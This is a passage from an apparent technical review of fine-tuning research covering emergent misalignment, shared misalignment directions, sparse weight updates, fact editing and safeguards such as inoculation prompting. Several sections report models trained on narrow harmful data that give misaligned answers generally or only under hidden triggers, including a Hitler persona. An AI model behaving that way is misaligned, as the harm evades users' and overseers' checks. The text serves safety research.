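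The correlation would probably be weaker for single prompts, because averaging over groups removes much of the variation. Li and colleagues also report the best layer for each model, although the pattern appeared in many layers. With the three advice datasets, but not with insecure code, open-ended prompts tended to lie closer to the training data, so part of the relationship may come from the freedom these prompts leave for a harmful answer. When they added a random token to the end of a prompt, the harmfulness of the answers could change considerably, and distance did not predict the change.

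The form of the training data mattered as well as its content. Li and colleagues rewrote medical advice as programming exercises, for example by turning a question about donating blood into a request for a function. They also rewrote the insecure code as advice. The code versions produced about half as much misalignment as the advice versions of the same content. The usual test questions are conversational, so they resemble the advice data more than the code.

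Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues measured how fine-tuning moves a model's hidden states by subtracting each prompt's hidden state before fine-tuning from its state afterward. They found the main directions in which the training prompts had moved, then reconstructed each test prompt's movement from the average movement and up to 128 of these directions. At the last token of the prompt, the reconstruction had a cosine similarity of 0.7 to 0.9 with the real movement, so training and test prompts had largely moved in the same directions.

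The more a test prompt's representations overlapped with those of the training prompts before fine-tuning, the more similarly they shifted during it. In a middle layer, this overlap accounted for 84 percent of the variation in how well the reconstruction worked, compared with 3 percent for overlap with random directions. In the last layer, overlap with the training prompts accounted for only 26 percent. These measurements all come from LoRA training of two closely related Qwen models, and they track shifts in representations, not harm. They do fit the first-order rule that training on one text most affects texts with similar gradients.

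### The dispute over a shared direction

If different harmful datasets all strengthened the same general tendency, a developer could monitor or block that tendency without knowing which tokens caused it. Soligo and colleagues reported evidence of such a shared tendency in 2025. They averaged a model's hidden states separately over misaligned and aligned answers, and called the difference between the averages its misalignment direction. Models trained on different datasets had very similar directions, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. Removing the direction found in one model also reduced misalignment in others.

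Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, also looked for shared parts of the network. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 3B separately on the medical, financial and sports advice. For each resulting model, they copied the output of one attention head at a time into the original model and measured how far this moved the hidden state toward the misalignment direction. Three of the 368 heads were in the top five for all three models. They then had each fine-tuned model generate text with the outputs of its top five heads replaced by those of the original model.

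| Training data | Misaligned answers | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The selected heads clearly contribute to misalignment, though the test used only nine prompts, with 16 answers each. It is unclear whether they do so for every kind of harmful data, because all three datasets consist of bad advice in the same conversational form.

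Li and colleagues found that the similarity does not hold outside this group of datasets. They compared directions from models trained on advice, on insecure code and on statements of unpopular taste, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. They averaged each figure over layers.

| Model | Datasets compared | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical and financial advice | 0.77 |
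| Olmo 3.1 32B | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and unpopular taste | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and unpopular taste as code | −0.12 |

Models trained on insecure code give fewer coherent misaligned answers, so their directions may be harder to estimate, and a poor estimate would lower the similarity. But that is unlikely to explain the results when Li and colleagues removed directions from the Olmo model trained on medical advice. Removing the model's own direction reduced misaligned answers from 4.5 to 1.3 percent, while removing the direction found in the insecure-code model raised them to 15.3 percent. This is a single test on one model, but it shows that blocking a direction found with one dataset can increase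 misaligned answers in a model trained on another.

Li and colleagues also reject the idea that fine-tuning switches the model to a general "evil persona". When they told the original models to be evil instead of fine-tuning them, the correlation between harmfulness and distance averaged only −0.08. But it varied widely between models. It was −0.66 for Olmo, about the same as after fine-tuning, and +0.69 for Gemma. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence against a persona explanation for some models than for others.

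On the current evidence, similar datasets seem to share a direction, while datasets in very different formats may not. The resulting behavior also varies between models. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets, computing the loss only on the assistant's answers, and measured changes in eight behaviors, including deception, discrimination and flattery. They excluded test questions on the subject of the training data. On a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (the largest possible increase in a behavior), the average change ranged from 0.57 in Ministral 3 14B to 0.001 in Qwen3.8 27B. One possible reason for Qwen's small change is that LoRA could adjust the attention weights in only 16 of its 64 layers.

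Domingues and colleagues also compared pairs of fine-tuned models that gave exactly the same share of misaligned answers to Betley and colleagues' eight questions. In 68 percent of these pairs, the models differed by more than 0.2 on at least one behavior. Models trained on insecure code averaged zero misaligned answers to these questions, but their discrimination score rose by 0.18. Masud and Parvez used the same eight-question procedure, so the near-zero rates of misaligned answers from their masked students don't rule out changes in other behaviors.

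## Which weights change, and does changing fewer of them narrow the effect?

Loss masking limits which tokens a model learns from, but any weight can still change. A developer might instead try to limit which weights change. Some training seems to change only some of the weights even without such a limit. After reinforcement learning, for example, most of the stored weights often have the same values as before.

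*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared public models before and after training, counting a weight as unchanged if its two values differed by at most 0.00001. Reinforcement learning, which in this study includes preference methods such as DPO, left 68.5 to 96 percent of the weights unchanged, while SFT left only 6 to 15 percent unchanged. The share was 86 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning for over 8,000 steps.

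The changed weights were spread across the network. Nearly every weight matrix had a similar share of them, except for the small normalization layers, which hardly changed. The updates also had almost full rank, between 99.2 and 99.8 percent of the maximum. An update can change few weights and still have high rank. For example, changing only the diagonal of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix affects 0.02 percent of its entries but can produce a full-rank update. LoRA, by contrast, makes a low-rank update that changes nearly every entry.

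Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated two training runs, freezing all the weights except those that had changed the first time. The new models scored slightly higher on average than those from the first runs, 41.9 against 40.3 after DPO and 72.2 against 69.8 after PRIME, a reinforcement learning method. After PRIME, 90.5 percent of the weights matched those from the first run. Many of these matched automatically, because they were frozen in the second run and hadn't changed in the first. Judging by the public PRIME model, 77 percent of the weights may have matched for this reason. If so, fewer than 60 percent of the trained weights reached the same values. The method also requires a full run to find the weights, so a developer can't use it to choose them in advance.

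### The count depends on the tolerance

A fixed tolerance of 0.00001 misses large relative changes in small weights. For example, a weight that doubles from 0.000001 to 0.000002 counts as unchanged. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore counted a weight as unchanged only if its stored value was exactly the same. It studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks whether an answer is correct. By this measure, RLVR left 36 to 92 percent of the weights unchanged, compared with 0.6 to 18.8 percent for SFT.

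The table shows how much the tolerance matters for individual models. For the first four, the strict figures use Mukherjee and colleagues' smallest tolerance, 0.00000001. For the last two, the strict figures are Zhu and colleagues' exact counts, and the looser figures come from *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026).

| Model after training | Unchanged, strict comparison | Unchanged, tolerance of 0.00001 |
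|---|---|---|
| Eurus 7B | 71.8% | 96.0% |
| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | 52.5% | 80.8% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 76.0% | 81.4% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 68.1% | 68.5% |
| DeepScaleR 1.5B | 53.8% | 77.4% |
| DeepCoder 1.5B | 45.5% | 70.3% |

Reinforcement learning usually changes fewer stored weights than SFT under either count, but the training method may not be the reason. When Mukherjee and colleagues used SFT to train a model on correct answers from its own distribution, 91 percent of its weights stayed the same. In a DPO model trained on unfamiliar answers, only 8 percent of the weights stayed the same. SFT runs also vary widely. Wu and colleagues compared two SFT models trained on mathematics from the same 1.5-billion-parameter starting model, and found 12 percent of the weights unchanged in one and 60 percent in the other.

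Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that the share of weights left unchanged depends mainly on how closely the training text resembles what the model would write itself, because text like the model's own requires little change. With Adam, small gradients alone wouldn't leave so many weights unchanged, but gradients that keep changing sign would. Removing two other possible causes, gradient clipping and the penalty for moving away from the original model, lowered the unchanged share only from 69.8 to 68.8 percent.

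### How rounding hides small steps

Rounding causes many of the missing changes. Most language models store their weights in bf16 (bfloat16), a 16-bit number format with one bit for the sign, eight for the scale and seven for the digits. Seven bits allow 128 evenly spaced values between one power of two and the next, so the gaps grow with the numbers. Neighboring values are about 0.008 apart between 1 and 2, and 0.0625 apart between 8 and 16.

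A stored weight changes only if a step takes it more than halfway to the next value its number format can represent. Miahi and Belilovsky put this threshold at roughly 1/256 of the weight's absolute value. A step of 0.000001 would therefore change a weight of 0.0001, where the threshold is about 0.0000004, but not a weight of 0.02, where it is about 0.00008.

Most weights in a language model are too large for a single small training step to change their stored values. At a learning rate of 0.000003, a typical Adam step can change only weights smaller than about 0.0008 in magnitude. Miahi and Belilovsky examined five models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and found that about 95 to 98 percent of the weights were larger than that. This agrees well with their training runs, in which about 99 percent of the stored weights stayed the same from one step to the next.

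The small steps are lost for good if the training program keeps only the bf16 weights. Many programs also keep a copy of the weights in float32, a much finer format, where small steps can add up. The weight of 0.02 then needs about 80 steps of 0.000001 in the same direction before its bf16 value changes, or four steps of 0.00002. Reinforcement learning usually uses lower learning rates than SFT because it easily becomes unstable. In Miahi and Belilovsky's experiments, it became unstable at learning rates above about 0.000005.

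Several results support this explanation:

- Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate in reinforcement learning, and most of the apparent sparsity disappeared.
- They also cite Shenfeld and colleagues, who found that it mostly vanished when the program stored the weights in float32, with no improvement on the task.
- *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) describes the same contrast between a float32 update that can be nearly dense and a bf16 difference with about 99 percent zeros.
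- *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that training directly in bf16 needs a higher learning rate to make up for the steps that rounding removes, and that the share of changed weights grows with that rate.

A sparse update is therefore not evidence of a sparse gradient. Mukherjee and colleagues compared the stored weights in 21 saved versions of the PRIME model and inferred that about 70 percent had remained untouched throughout training. But a stored weight can stay the same while its gradient is nonzero, and nearly every weight in Miahi and Belilovsky's runs had a nonzero gradient.

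Zhu and colleagues argue that rounding can't be the whole explanation, because their training software keeps float32 values in which small updates accumulate. If a weight still has the same bf16 value after hundreds of steps, its updates must have been small relative to its size or canceled out. The pattern of changed weights therefore gives some information about which weights training moved consistently in one direction. But the number of changed weights is a poor measure of how much the model changed, because it can rise sharply with a different number format while performance on the task stays the same.

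### Do different runs change the same weights?

Zhu and colleagues compared five reinforcement learning runs that started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model but used different data and algorithms. For each pair of runs, they divided the number of weights that changed in both by the number that changed in at least one. In the query matrix of one middle layer, the average was 0.58; it would have been 0.43 if the runs had changed weights independently. The changes formed stripes along particular rows or columns of the matrices early in training.

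They attribute this overlap to the geometry of the pretrained model. To test this, they rotated or rearranged the attention matrices in two layers of a 4-billion-parameter model without changing its outputs. After training, the overlap with an ordinary run fell to chance in those two layers and stayed high in the others.

The test shows that the footprint depends on how the pretrained weights are arranged, but it doesn't rule out rounding as a simpler cause. Small weights are the easiest to change in bf16, and all the runs start with the same small weights, so rounding alone would produce some overlap. Rotating a matrix also changes which of its stored weights are small, so rounding could contribute to the test's result.

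#### Principal weights

Zhu and colleagues also asked whether training changes the weights that matter most to the pretrained model. They used an earlier definition of these "principal weights", which works as follows:

1. Write the weight matrix as a sum of outer products, ordered from strongest to weakest. This is the singular value decomposition.
2. Add up only the k strongest ones.
3. Choose the positions with the largest absolute values in this simplified matrix, for example the top half.

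A large weight is not always a principal one. The matrix with rows (8.2, 2.4) and (2.4, 6.8) is the sum of two outer products with strengths 10 and 5. Keeping only the stronger one gives a simplified matrix with rows (6.4, 4.8) and (4.8, 3.6). The weight of 6.8 is the second largest in the original matrix, but its position has the smallest value in the simplified matrix, so it is the least principal of the four.

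Reinforcement learning changed fewer of the principal weights than chance would predict, and more of the small ones. Rounding could again account for part of this, since principal weights tend to be large. The paper's other measurements depend less on rounding. They show that SFT changed both the orientation and the strength of the weight matrices' strongest directions considerably more than reinforcement learning did. One of these comparisons used two versions of a 14-billion-parameter model with about the same math performance, so the difference is unlikely to come only from how much each had learned.

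### Training only chosen weights

A developer can also make the update sparse by freezing some weights. Whether this narrows the effect depends on which weights remain trainable. Under the first-order rule, each trainable weight adds a term to the tangent kernel, equal to its slope for the trained prediction times its slope for the tested one. The table gives made-up slopes for a model with four weights.

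| Weight | Slope, trained prediction | Slope, other prediction | Adds to trained change | Adds to other change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| b | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| c | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| d | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | | | 10 | 5 |

With all four weights trainable, the other prediction changes half as much as the trained one. Training only a and d removes this side effect, training only b and c makes it as large as the intended change, and training only a and b leaves the ratio at one half. Each of these choices freezes half the weights, so the size of the side effect depends on which weights are frozen. Freezing a random half of a large model's weights would reduce the intended change and the side effects by about the same factor, so the model would need more training to learn the task and would end up with about the same side effects.

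#### How sparse methods choose

Sparse fine-tuning methods differ mainly in how they choose which weights to train. *Pay Attention to Small Weights* (2025) proposes NanoAdam, which trains the smallest weights and updates the selection during training. The paper observes that large gradients tend to fall on small weights, so training those should help with the new task, and leaving the large weights unchanged should preserve what the model learned in pretraining. NanoAdam also saves memory and works with higher learning rates.

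Sparse memory fine-tuning adds new weights to the model as memory layers, tables of keys and values that the model looks up. Each training step updates only the rows that the model reads most heavily for the current batch. Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, tested it with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical exam questions, where accuracy rose by 2.5 percentage points. Their two measures of forgetting, perplexity on Wikipedia text and accuracy on trivia questions, stayed within about one point of the original model.

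LoRA and full fine-tuning improved exam scores more than the sparse method did, but they caused clearly more forgetting on both measures. That difference in forgetting might shrink if all three methods stopped at the same exam score. Gupta and colleagues also tried two rules for choosing memory rows, one based on KL divergence and the other on TF-IDF, a score that favors items common in one text and rare elsewhere. The trade-off between the two measures of forgetting differed between the rules, so the choice of rows affects which old skills get worse, even when the method is otherwise the same.

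*From Parameters to Data* (2026) presents P2D, which freezes the MLP layers and 90 percent of the attention heads and trains on a selected tenth of the data. Full SFT on the same tenth lowered the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 74.2 to 56.3, and the score on ARC-Challenge from 88.1 to 61.9. P2D forgot substantially less than both full SFT and LoRA. P2D and full SFT used the same data, so the choice of examples can't explain the difference between them. However, a drop of 18 points on MMLU after training on so little data suggests that the full SFT run's settings were too aggressive. Lowering the learning rate prevented most of the forgetting in Wu, Tam and colleagues' experiments, so full SFT with a lower learning rate would be a fairer baseline.

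#### Principal against non-principal weights

Zhu and colleagues tested their account by running reinforcement learning on only some of the weights of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They averaged the scores over four mathematics benchmarks.

| Weights trained | Share of weights | Score after 320 steps | Score after 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 57.4 | 58.6 |
| Principal | 50% | 53.8 | 55.4 |
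| Non-principal | 50% | 55.4 | 56.9 |
| Small | 59% | 56.7 | 57.8 |
| Non-principal or small | 74% | 56.2 | 58.4 |
| Random | 74% | 55.3 | 56.9 |

Training only the principal weights gave the lowest score at both steps, while training the non-principal and small ones came close to full training by step 500. The two equal-sized halves differed by about 1.5 points, which is modest evidence because each row appears to come from a single run. The random selection, which included more weights, also matched the non-principal half at step 500.

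Rounding may have limited changes to the principal weights here too. The learning rate was only 0.000001, and large weights need many steps in the same direction before their bf16 values change. Consistent with this, the model's predictions diverged most slowly from the original model's, as measured by KL divergence, in the run that trained only the principal weights. The model also learned less mathematics in that run.

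PiSSA, a version of LoRA that starts from a weight matrix's strongest directions, gave no clear improvement over ordinary LoRA in reinforcement learning and often collapsed earlier at high learning rates. Zhu and colleagues conclude that methods designed for supervised fine-tuning can work badly in reinforcement learning. All these tests scored the models on mathematics, the subject the models were trained on, so they don't show which choice of weights best preserves other skills.

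### Sparse updates can still interfere

If a sparse update were a self-contained addition to a model, combining two such updates should give a model the skills from both. Wu and colleagues tested this by merging models, which means combining their weights without further training. The simplest method averages the two models' values for each weight. The table shows the results for two pairs of 7-billion-parameter models.

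| Model | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 86.0% | 71.5% |
| First reinforcement learning model | 87.3% | 72.5% |
| Second reinforcement learning model | 90.8% | 80.1% |
| Average of these two | 82.4% | 63.0% |
| First SFT model | 86.8% | 71.5% |
| Second SFT model | 86.2% | 45.5% |
| Average of these two | 94.2% | 71.9% |

Averaging the two reinforcement learning models produced a model worse than either of them and worse than the original. Averaging halves each model's update, which alone should put performance between that of the original and the trained models. The two updates must therefore have interfered, even though each left more than three quarters of the stored weights unchanged. The SFT models changed far more weights, but averaging them did not cause such damage.

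Wu and colleagues found interference when they merged a math model with a coding model, even though only 1.9 percent of all weights had moved in opposite directions. The coding model had solved 36.6 percent of the programming problems in the HumanEval benchmark, but the merged model solved 15.2 percent. Some of these scores may partly reflect the format of the answers. The coding model scored 4.8 percent on grade-school math problems but 57.3 percent on harder ones, which is hard to explain by mathematical ability.

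Wu and colleagues trace the problem to the directions of the updates. For two pairs of reinforcement learning models, the updates were nearly perpendicular in almost every layer. Perpendicular updates can still change the same weights. For example, (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, −1, 0, 0) both change only the first two. In the 7-billion-parameter pair, 11.5 percent of the weights had changed in both models, and about half of these had moved in opposite directions, as expected from unrelated updates. In the math and coding pair, only a tenth of the shared changes had opposite signs, so perpendicular updates are probably not a general rule.

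Wu and colleagues' analysis of individual layers is closer to what Mukherjee and colleagues found. Reinforcement learning changed the layers between input and output by similar amounts, regardless of depth, and rarely changed the input embeddings or the output matrix. SFT also mostly changed those layers, but it changed the output matrix substantially, which Wu and colleagues relate to SFT training the model to match given answers. Neither method confined its changes to a few layers that a developer could inspect or restore separately.

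### Changes at a minority of output tokens

The effects of reinforcement learning can also look sparse in a model's output. Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team (2026), in *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning*, compared the token probabilities of several models before and after training. At most positions in solutions to competition problems, they had barely changed. To find out whether the few large changes accounted for the improvement, the team combined the two models as they wrote:

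1. The original model chooses the next token.
2. The program subtracts the token's log-probability under the original model from its log-probability under the trained one.
3. If the difference is below a chosen negative threshold, the trained model chooses a token to replace it.
4. The original model continues from there.

Replacing about 10 percent of the tokens this way was enough to match the trained model's accuracy. Choosing positions by entropy or KL divergence required more replacements, up to about 30 percent. Random replacement improved accuracy much more slowly.

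The Qwen Pilot Team attributes the pattern to unlikely tokens, which the model rarely generates but which dominate training because their gradients are larger. When the team excluded the least likely tokens while the model was generating its practice answers, reinforcement learning improved the model much less.

These changes in output don't show that only a few weights are responsible or that the change in behavior is narrow. A tenth of a 5,000-token solution is 500 tokens, and each replacement affects everything the original model writes next. The experiment used mathematics problems, so it doesn't show how many tokens change in conversations about other subjects.

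### Do different token masks change different weights?

Showing how the choice of supervised tokens affects which weights change would require training the same model on the same data under different token masks, then comparing which individual weights changed. No such study seems to have been published, though several experiments have measured something close. Kowsher and Chen compared how far whole groups of matrices moved when training through different numbers of positions, but they stopped gradients as well as masking the loss. Wu, Tam and colleagues measured the length of the weight update when they masked surprising tokens, but length doesn't show which weights changed.

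*The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* (2026) masks chosen groups of tokens within a single reinforcement learning update and measures the effect on the probability of another token. Most tokens had almost no influence on one another. The strongest effects were between two occurrences of the same token where the model was unsure. The experiment used SGD because Adam's first step would have hidden the differences between tokens. It did not measure which weights changed.

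Scoring fewer tokens wouldn't automatically leave more weights unchanged, because the bf16 threshold doesn't depend on how many tokens count in the loss, and Adam largely cancels the overall size of the gradient. But a mask that removes surprising tokens might leave more weights unchanged, since the remaining text would be closer to what the model would write itself, and a mask that keeps only surprising tokens might leave fewer unchanged.

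A fair comparison of two masks must control the size of the steps, which depends on how the program averages the masked loss. In *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026), which trains on 20 percent of the answer tokens in reinforcement learning, the choice of average makes about a fivefold difference. With SGD, this choice alone could determine which changes are lost to rounding. The comparison also needs float32 weights and repeated runs. When Mukherjee and colleagues changed only the random seed, about 60 percent of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 37 percent expected by chance. The difference could be attributed to the masks only if two masks produced clearly less overlap than two seeds.

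## How can a change in behavior be kept narrow?

Changing a model's answer to one factual question is about the smallest change in behavior a developer might want. Researchers call this model editing. They describe a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, and an edit replaces the object. For example, an edited model should complete "The president of the United States is" with a different name and otherwise behave as before. Only the new name's tokens count in the loss, so fact editing is the most direct test of whether training on a few tokens keeps the change in behavior narrow.

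### Editing a fact with an answer-only loss

Researchers usually score edits in three ways. Success is the share of edited prompts that get the new answer, and the paraphrase score is the same share for reworded prompts. Locality is the share of answers about unrelated facts that stay the same. In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) replaced locality with the average score on five general benchmarks, which they consider a stricter check for damage.

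Plain fine-tuning had a reputation for failing at this task, which Yang and colleagues attribute to how earlier researchers set it up. One older version, FT-L, computes the loss only on the last token of the new answer and limits how much each weight can change. A later version, FT-M, computes the loss on the whole answer and masks the prompt. Both train on one fact until the model has learned it, then move to the next. Yang and colleagues compared this order with ordinary fine-tuning, which goes through all the facts several times. These are the results for editing 1,000 facts in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, which averaged 57.3 on the general benchmarks before editing.

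| Supervised tokens | Order of training | Success | Paraphrase | General benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last answer token | Fact by fact | 0.0% | 0.0% | 15.0 |
| Last answer token | All facts, repeatedly | 0.0% | 0.1% | 23.5 |
| Whole answer | Fact by fact | 75.3% | 67.2% | 28.3 |
| Whole answer | All facts, repeatedly | 99.7% | 91.8% | 39.3 |

FT-L, which computes the loss only on the last token of the answer, supervised the fewest tokens, yet it taught the model none of the new answers and did the most damage. If the new answer is "San Francisco", training on "Francisco" alone doesn't teach the model to begin with "San", and the tests required the model to generate the whole answer. The comparison may be unfair to FT-L, because Yang and colleagues added an end-of-text token to every answer. If that token counted as the last one, FT-L trained the model only to end its answer.

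Training fact by fact also let later edits overwrite earlier ones. By the end, success had dropped to 51 percent on the first fifth of the facts, compared with 96 percent on the last fifth. Going through all the facts repeatedly fixed this, but the general benchmarks recovered only when each training step averaged the gradients of many facts. Yang and colleagues combined these changes with training in one well-chosen part of the network. With 3,000 facts, Llama 3 then reached 99.0 percent success and 75.8 percent on paraphrases, with a benchmark average of 57.0. AlphaEdit, a specialized editing method, reached 64.5 percent success and 40.6 percent on paraphrases, with a benchmark average of 54.7. In a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, their method inserted 100,000 facts with 99.8 percent success, and the benchmark average fell from 64.8 to 62.5.

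#### Does locating the fact help?

Many editing methods first search for the layers where the model seems to store a fact, then change the weights there. Yang and colleagues tested whether the location matters by separately training each of 160 places in Llama 3, ranging from a single MLP matrix to an entire layer. The edits succeeded almost perfectly at nearly all of them. This fits the imprint-and-shift mechanism, which can write a new association into any MLP that receives the prompt.

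The location did affect everything else. Training early layers tended to give better paraphrase scores, while training later layers preserved general abilities better. Training one MLP matrix did less damage than training a whole layer, but the new fact carried over less well to other wordings. The best location was layer 22 in Llama and layer 6 in Qwen. Developers therefore have good reason to test several locations for side effects, but finding where the old fact is stored does little to help them insert the new one.

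Good benchmark scores don't prove that an edit is local. Katz and colleagues inserted almost every new fact into GPT-2 XL by adding a single outer product, but this nearly halved accuracy on related facts. Average loss is even less sensitive to such side effects. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) reports that one factual edit left cross-entropy on general Wikipedia text essentially unchanged in all 20 of its trials.

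An edit can also be too narrow. The CounterFact dataset tests each new fact with irrelevant text in front of the prompt. Qwen2.5 7B gave the new answer to 99.7 percent of the original prompts, but to only 11.8 percent of those with extra text. Adding varied contexts to the training data helps, but requires supervising more examples.

### Penalties and added data

A mask on the prompt puts no limit on how the model changes elsewhere. A developer can add such a limit to the loss by penalizing differences from the original model:

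loss = cross-entropy + λ · KL divergence from the original model

In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) compared this penalty with other safeguards that a company could build into a fine-tuning service. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on four datasets of subtly harmful answers: insecure code and bad legal, medical and security advice. A good safeguard should prevent harmful answers to general questions but still let the model learn the narrow behavior, because a safeguard that blocked all learning would also prevent those harmful answers.

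The other safeguards work as follows:

- A feature penalty, called LDIFS, limits how far the hidden states move from those of the original model.
- Preventive steering adds an "evil" vector to the hidden states during training and removes it afterward. The vector already makes harmful answers more likely, so the weights have less need to move in that direction.
- Inoculation prompting has the same aim, but uses a system prompt that tells the model to be evil.
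- Interleaving mixes ordinary questions and answers into the harmful data.

Kaczér and colleagues also developed a way to choose the ordinary examples. They measured each answer's average loss under models that were already misaligned and under an aligned one, and gave it the score

score = (misaligned loss − aligned loss) / (aligned loss + ε)

where ε is a small constant. A high score marks an answer that a misaligned model finds unlikely, so training on it should oppose the harmful tendency. They left out refusals, which had made the models incoherent, and never used a misaligned model trained on the dataset they were defending against. The table averages their results over the four datasets.

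| Safeguard | Misaligned, general questions | Misaligned, trained subject | Incoherent, general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% | 18.1% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% | 1.3% |
| Feature penalty | 18.8% | 36.0% | 17.8% |
| Preventive steering | 0.8% | 22.8% | 4.1% |
| Inoculation prompt | 11.5% | 34.6% | 14.0% |
| 5% ordinary data, random | 2.2% | 35.5% | 18.5% |
| 5% ordinary data, selected | 1.0% | 36.3% | 13.4% |

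Adding selected data was the only safeguard that nearly eliminated the general harm, preserved the trained behavior and made the answers more coherent. Each result comes from one run, and Kaczér and colleagues tuned the strength of each method beforehand. Still, the gap between 1 and 19 percent is large, and a similar gap appeared in a 32-billion-parameter model. Selecting the data requires a few misaligned models, each run once over the candidate examples, and training then takes about 5 percent longer.

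The KL penalty halved the narrow behavior because it applied to the same answers the model was supposed to learn. It did even more harm on algebra problems in which the arithmetic operators had swapped meanings. Ordinary fine-tuning solved 30 to 38 percent of these problems, depending on the difficulty, while the model with the KL penalty solved at most 1 percent. Yet the penalty did no harm when the model learned to answer questions in Faroese, a language it had hardly seen.

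The penalty's weight of 0.1 doesn't obviously explain this failure. Suppose the original model is almost certain of one token, but the training answer has another, to which the fine-tuned model gives probability p. If the penalty measures the divergence from the original prediction to the new one, the loss is about −log p − 0.1 log(1 − p). This is lowest at p = 1/1.1, or about 0.91, so the model should still learn the new token. If the penalty measures the divergence in the other direction, and the original model gave the new token a probability of one in a million, the best p is still about 0.7. The penalty may have been stronger in practice than its weight suggests, for instance if the program summed it over tokens but averaged the cross-entropy.

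Preventive steering failed in reinforcement learning. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 66 to 91 percent on math problems with ordinary training, but dropped to 38 percent with the evil vector at the strength used in the other experiments. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on answers it writes itself, so a vector that distorts those answers also spoils the training data. Mixing in ordinary examples did not reduce the improvement.

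#### When mixing hides the change

Mixing in ordinary examples can teach a model when to behave badly instead of teaching it not to, which seriously weakens the evidence for mixing. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20 percent of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual test questions, but when the researchers changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned.

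The same pattern appeared with insecure code. Even when insecure code made up 90 percent of the training mixture, less than 0.4 percent of GPT-4o's answers to ordinary questions were misaligned. The rate was 25 percent when a system prompt asked for answers in the form of a Python string. With that prompt, the rate was 22 percent even when only a fifth of the mixture was insecure code. Training on 10,000 harmless conversations after the insecure code worked better than mixing the data, leaving a rate of 0.41 percent with the Python string prompt.

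Kaczér and colleagues asked their general questions in three formats, but they didn't search for triggers specific to each dataset. The data they selected may therefore have limited some of the harm to certain contexts instead of preventing it.

### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting uses this dependence on context deliberately. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (*Inoculation Prompting*, 2025) add a system prompt to the training examples that asks for the behavior the model should not learn, then omit it when they use the model. In one test, they trained GPT-4.1 on math answers written in Spanish, in capital letters. With "You always speak in Spanish" in the training prompt, the model later answered unrelated questions in English, often in capitals. With a training prompt about capital letters, it answered in Spanish with normal capitalization.

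Their explanation is consistent with the gradient of the loss. The prompt makes Spanish words likely before training starts, so the error p − y on those words is small. Capital letters are still unlikely, so they produce most of the gradient. Inoculation therefore reduces the gradient from unwanted features while keeping every answer token in the loss. It can work even when the same token has both features, such as a capitalized Spanish word. A mask would have to keep or remove both features together.

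The prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" also greatly reduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1 after training on insecure code, on cheating at tasks and on unpopular artistic tastes. The models still learned the narrow behavior. But Kaczér and colleagues found that the prompt helped only modestly in their 7-billion-parameter model. In their 32-billion-parameter model, it prevented the narrow behavior as well as the general harm.

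#### The prompt as a confound

Testing an inoculated model without its training prompt removes both a description of the unwanted trait and a phrase that was in every training example. The model may have associated everything it learned with that phrase, in which case both wanted and unwanted traits will be weaker without it. Even a fixed prompt on an unrelated subject can have this effect. Rewording the prompt many times during training weakens this association and can restore the wanted trait, but it often restores the unwanted one too.

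Tan and colleagues' results partly support the objection. For insecure code, they tested a placebo prompt that closely resembled a working one but didn't mention the flaws in the code. It failed to prevent emergent misalignment, so the prompt's meaning mattered there. However, inoculating GPT-4.1 against Spanish also made it use capital letters less, as the objection predicts. The reported benefit probably comes partly from real selectivity and partly from conditioning, in proportions that seem to differ between setups.

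Inoculated models can often still produce the unwanted behavior. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on personal facts that matched Hitler's biography, with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". They then asked the models their names, using the answer format from training. Without a system prompt, most of the inoculated models said "Hitler" no more than 1 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent for models trained without inoculation. With the inoculation prompt, they said it nearly every time. They also often adopted the persona when the prompt was "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

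Training on the model's own answers weakens the trigger but doesn't remove it. In another test, GPT-4.1 learned to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions. When the inoculation prompt was restored, 11.6 percent of the model's answers to general questions were misaligned if it had trained on its own wrong answers, compared with 21.6 percent if it had trained on another model's.

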